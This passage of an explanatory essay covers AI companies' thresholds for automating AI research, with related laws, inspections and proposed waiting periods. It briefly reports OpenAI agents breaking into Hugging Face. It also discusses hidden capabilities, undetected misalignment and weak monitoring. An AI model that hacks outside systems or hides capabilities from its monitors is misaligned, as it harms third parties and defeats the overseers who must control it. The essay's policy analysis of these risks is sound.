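Delaying its own progress is the largest sacrifice a company could make for safety. Carlsmith thinks that holding back capabilities would remain extremely important even if automated alignment research worked, because doing that research in a rush during an intelligence explosion would be very dangerous. In the example above, a company with an eight-month lead could take the six-month delay and still be ahead. A company with a two-month lead could stay ahead only if its competitors waited too, or if AI had become good enough at conceptual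 work to cut the delay to six weeks.

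## Rules that companies and governments attach to the threshold

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published rules for what they will do once their AI can do AI research. The rules are mostly voluntary, and each company decides when its rules apply. Laws in California, New York and the European Union cover some of the AI that companies use internally, but none limits how far or how fast a company may automate its research.

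### Three company thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first, which is close to Cotra's staff-removal test, is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than about five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must also plausibly be a large part of the cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

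Doubling the rate of progress takes more than doubling a year's gain. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined gain of ninefold. At twice the rate, one year would bring two years of progress, which is an 81-fold gain rather than an 18-fold one.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels for self-improvement. A model is High if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". It is Critical if it amounts to "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or if for several months it brings about new generations of models in a fifth of the time they took in 2024, for example one every four weeks.

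The automated research intern that OpenAI says it has built sounds a lot like the High level. The Critical level is much further off. Its speed test requires progress at five times the old pace, while Anthropic's threshold is twice the old pace. OpenAI would also need three months to confirm that it had crossed the Critical threshold, and at one generation every four weeks, it would have built about three new generations by then. The other test for Critical, whether a system is a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning, but according to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the framework has no criterion for telling such a system from today's narrowly superhuman ones.

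In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the lower critical level for AI research applies when people have used a model to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The higher level applies when a model could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. Version 3.1, from April 2026, still has critical levels for this kind of research and adds tracked capability levels (Google DeepMind, 2025), one of which covers stealth and a model's awareness of its situation. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the new version as an improvement that still relies on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

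| Company | Speed of progress | Replacing researchers | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice the normal rate, observed or expected | Could replace all its researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost | Publish risk reports and strengthen security and monitoring; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI (Critical) | Five times the 2024 pace for several months | A superhuman research scientist | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
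| Google DeepMind (September 2025 wording) | Substantially faster than in the past | Could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost | Tighten security and make a case for safety before release or large-scale internal use |

OpenAI's rule is the strictest as written, but the company has never specified which safeguards would be sufficient at the Critical level. It has also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections.

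### How Anthropic changed its threshold and then met it

Anthropic first added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024. The following March it split the threshold into two levels, the lower being the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower level, but admitted that it was getting harder to be confident of this and that it had to rely on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic completely rewrote the policy and dropped that level.

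Anthropic has since revised the definition twice more. In April it clarified that "double" refers to progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the speed test isn't met if progress is constant or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. This is sensible, because AI that merely offsets a slowdown need not lead to an explosion. But it also means that AI could take over much of the research without meeting the threshold, as long as it could not replace the staff entirely. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

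On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. In the filing, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both can be true, because one judgement is about a single model and the other is about where the company is heading. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is 1.9 times as fast as before, which also puts the company very near the threshold.

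METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published five days before the filing, agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The policy's original version committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it reached the next level of capability without adequate protections, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February rewrite removed this commitment. One executive explained that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

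Anthropic now plans to do several things at the threshold. It will run ambitious security research projects, log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for trouble, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that outsiders review. It promises to delay development in only two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model this capable, and it can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
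- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument, and its own protections are worse than theirs.

These promises apply when Anthropic is far ahead or when everyone else is already careful, but not in a close race with a careless competitor, where the danger is greatest. Anthropic argues that pausing alone in such a race could leave the least careful developers to set the pace, which may be true. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but nothing obliges it to.

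### An argument that expires at the threshold

So far, the main reason to think that AI models won't cause a catastrophe has been that they aren't able to. A given kind of catastrophe requires certain abilities, and if tests show that a model lacks them, it can't cause that catastrophe. This argument doesn't require knowing the model's aims, which is a great advantage while alignment is poorly understood. But it fails once a model gains those abilities, and a model that could replace Anthropic's research staff would have many of them.

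Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) therefore also argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The report says that if such misalignment does exist, Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent it from doing catastrophic harm.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the overall risk may depend on the first of these claims. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is badly misaligned, a 5% chance that it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 40% chance that safeguards fail to stop it. If these are independent, the overall risk is 0.04%. If the model is certain to be capable enough and the other two chances stay the same, the risk is 0.8%, or 20 times higher. To bring the risk back down to 0.04%, Anthropic would have to make its alignment training or its safeguards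 20 times less likely to fail.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this case for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

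The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their review was fairly light. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions. If they are right, Anthropic has done the least to establish the protections it will need most at the threshold.

It is also becoming harder to show that a model lacks an ability. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to set a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but could not find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks, partly because it made poor choices on an open-ended research task. A month earlier, METR had found that Anthropic's February report did not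 adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. A company can therefore be right that its model is safe but support that conclusion with a poor argument, which will be of little help in deciding about the next model.

### Laws on AI used inside companies

Most AI regulation applies when a company releases a model to the public, but a company can use a model for research long before that. On 15 July 2026, the date that Anthropic's August report covers, Anthropic used its most capable model only internally.

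California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, covers companies' internal use of their models. Its main requirements apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from their internal use of models and from models that get around oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. A company that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

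New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law, but companies must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, rather than California's usual 15 days.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the binding AI Act. Companies that sign the code agree to assess severe risks, including loss of control, throughout a model's life and to protect the model from theft by insiders. But the Act's duties apply only if a company places a model on the European market, and one of the Act's recitals exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. It is debatable whether a model that stays inside the company but helps build the next product counts as essential to that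 product.

Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper discuss this kind of uncertainty in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). They identify three gaps in the American and European rules that existed in 2025:

- Ambiguous scope may let a company treat an internal system as exempt.
- Companies assess a system at particular moments, although an internal system may change continuously.
- Regulators know far less than the company about what it is running, and may not know which questions to ask.

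The gaps between assessments would be a bigger problem if research accelerated. In Chan and colleagues' example of an intelligence explosion, the last three doublings of software quality take about two months, so all three could happen between consecutive quarterly summaries.

California's approach also gives companies a reason to promise little, because the law holds them to whatever they publish. Anthropic has a separate "frontier compliance framework" to meet the law's requirements. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes it as weaker than the company's voluntary policy, with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Mowshowitz reports that Dario Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI (2026) published a separate compliance document in May and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the basis for practices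 that go beyond the law. If companies put their strictest promises only in voluntary documents, regulators will struggle to enforce those promises.

### Inspectors, tools and waiting periods

Chan and colleagues want companies to report how far they have automated their research and to have inspectors working on site. The United States already stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. An inspector on site could notice changes between quarterly reports and ask to see things the company hadn't thought to mention, which would help with Kwon and Casper's second and third gaps. A government that wanted to slow research down would need to know how fast it was going, although reporting and inspection don't slow it down by themselves.

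On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is more about making a slowdown possible than about when to slow down.

Amodei (2026) went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He proposed giving evaluators inside companies the same access as employees, having democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of progress, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips.

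At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The government would be able to block risky training. Under the speed limit, a company with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei still considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

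Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a weaker version. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company will wait 14 days and has delayed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January.

The waiting period would set a minimum length for each round of self-improvement. If each round needed a much stronger model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six rounds a year, while a 14-day wait would allow up to 26. The longer wait would also give people more time to react. The Hugging Face incident took 38 days to understand, so a problem that took as long could be understood within a 60-day wait but not a 14-day one.

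The wait limits the number of rounds, though, not how much each one achieves. A company could keep using its older model during the wait and save up improvements for the next round. It might also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Five steps of 20% each make a model about 2.5 times as good, even if no single step produces a "much stronger" model. The law would therefore have to apply to the total gain since the last wait.

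### Objections to pacing

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Karpf (2026) also distrusts Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which discusses the September essay, but he agrees that a commercial race is dangerous and wants regulation. He doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked everybody to slow down.

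A leaked bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress gives this suspicion some support. Mowshowitz writes that it would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. But postponing a training run is a real sacrifice if the company would otherwise have been ready to start. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors don't seem to have minded much. Capture is a stronger objection to letting companies write or apply the rules than to having a waiting period, which would burden the leading company more than a competitor with no strong new model to hold back.

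Slowing down also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei feels this personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About ten million people die of cancer each year, so if a 90-day wait delayed a complete cure by the same amount, roughly 2.5 million more people would die, or about 0.03% of those alive today. The wait would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.03 percentage points. Someone like Hubinger, who puts that chance above 10%, would probably think the wait worthwhile, but someone who considers extinction almost impossible would not. This death toll is probably too high for a single wait, since a new medicine has to go through trials whatever the pace of AI research, but a law would require another wait for each much stronger model, which could add to the toll.

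Rivals are a harder problem, and a national law would solve only part of it. The law would bind every American company at once, so none would have to stop alone, but it would not bind developers in China. If they were two months behind, a single wait of 60 to 90 days could use up the whole lead. Amodei proposes pairing export controls that slow China's developers with talks with its government, but the controls may make China less willing to talk. A wait shortens the lead by less if the competitor relies on copying published methods, because it has less to copy while the leader waits.

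The last objection is that the thresholds are too vague to enforce. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, experts disagreed about whether the model had reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The same article included the view that the definition might require a more severe kind of vulnerability. Hacking is easier to define than research ability, because an attack either succeeds or fails.

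*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that independent bodies should decide when a company has crossed a threshold. Outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and hacking risks, but none tested it for self-improvement. Independent judges would remove the conflict of interest and could apply one standard to every company. They would still have to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Even the observed acceleration is uncertain, as METR's wide range for Anthropic alone shows. A regulator could avoid this problem by using a cruder trigger, such as the amount of compute a company uses to run automated researchers. An inspector could measure that amount, but the trigger would sometimes stop harmless work.
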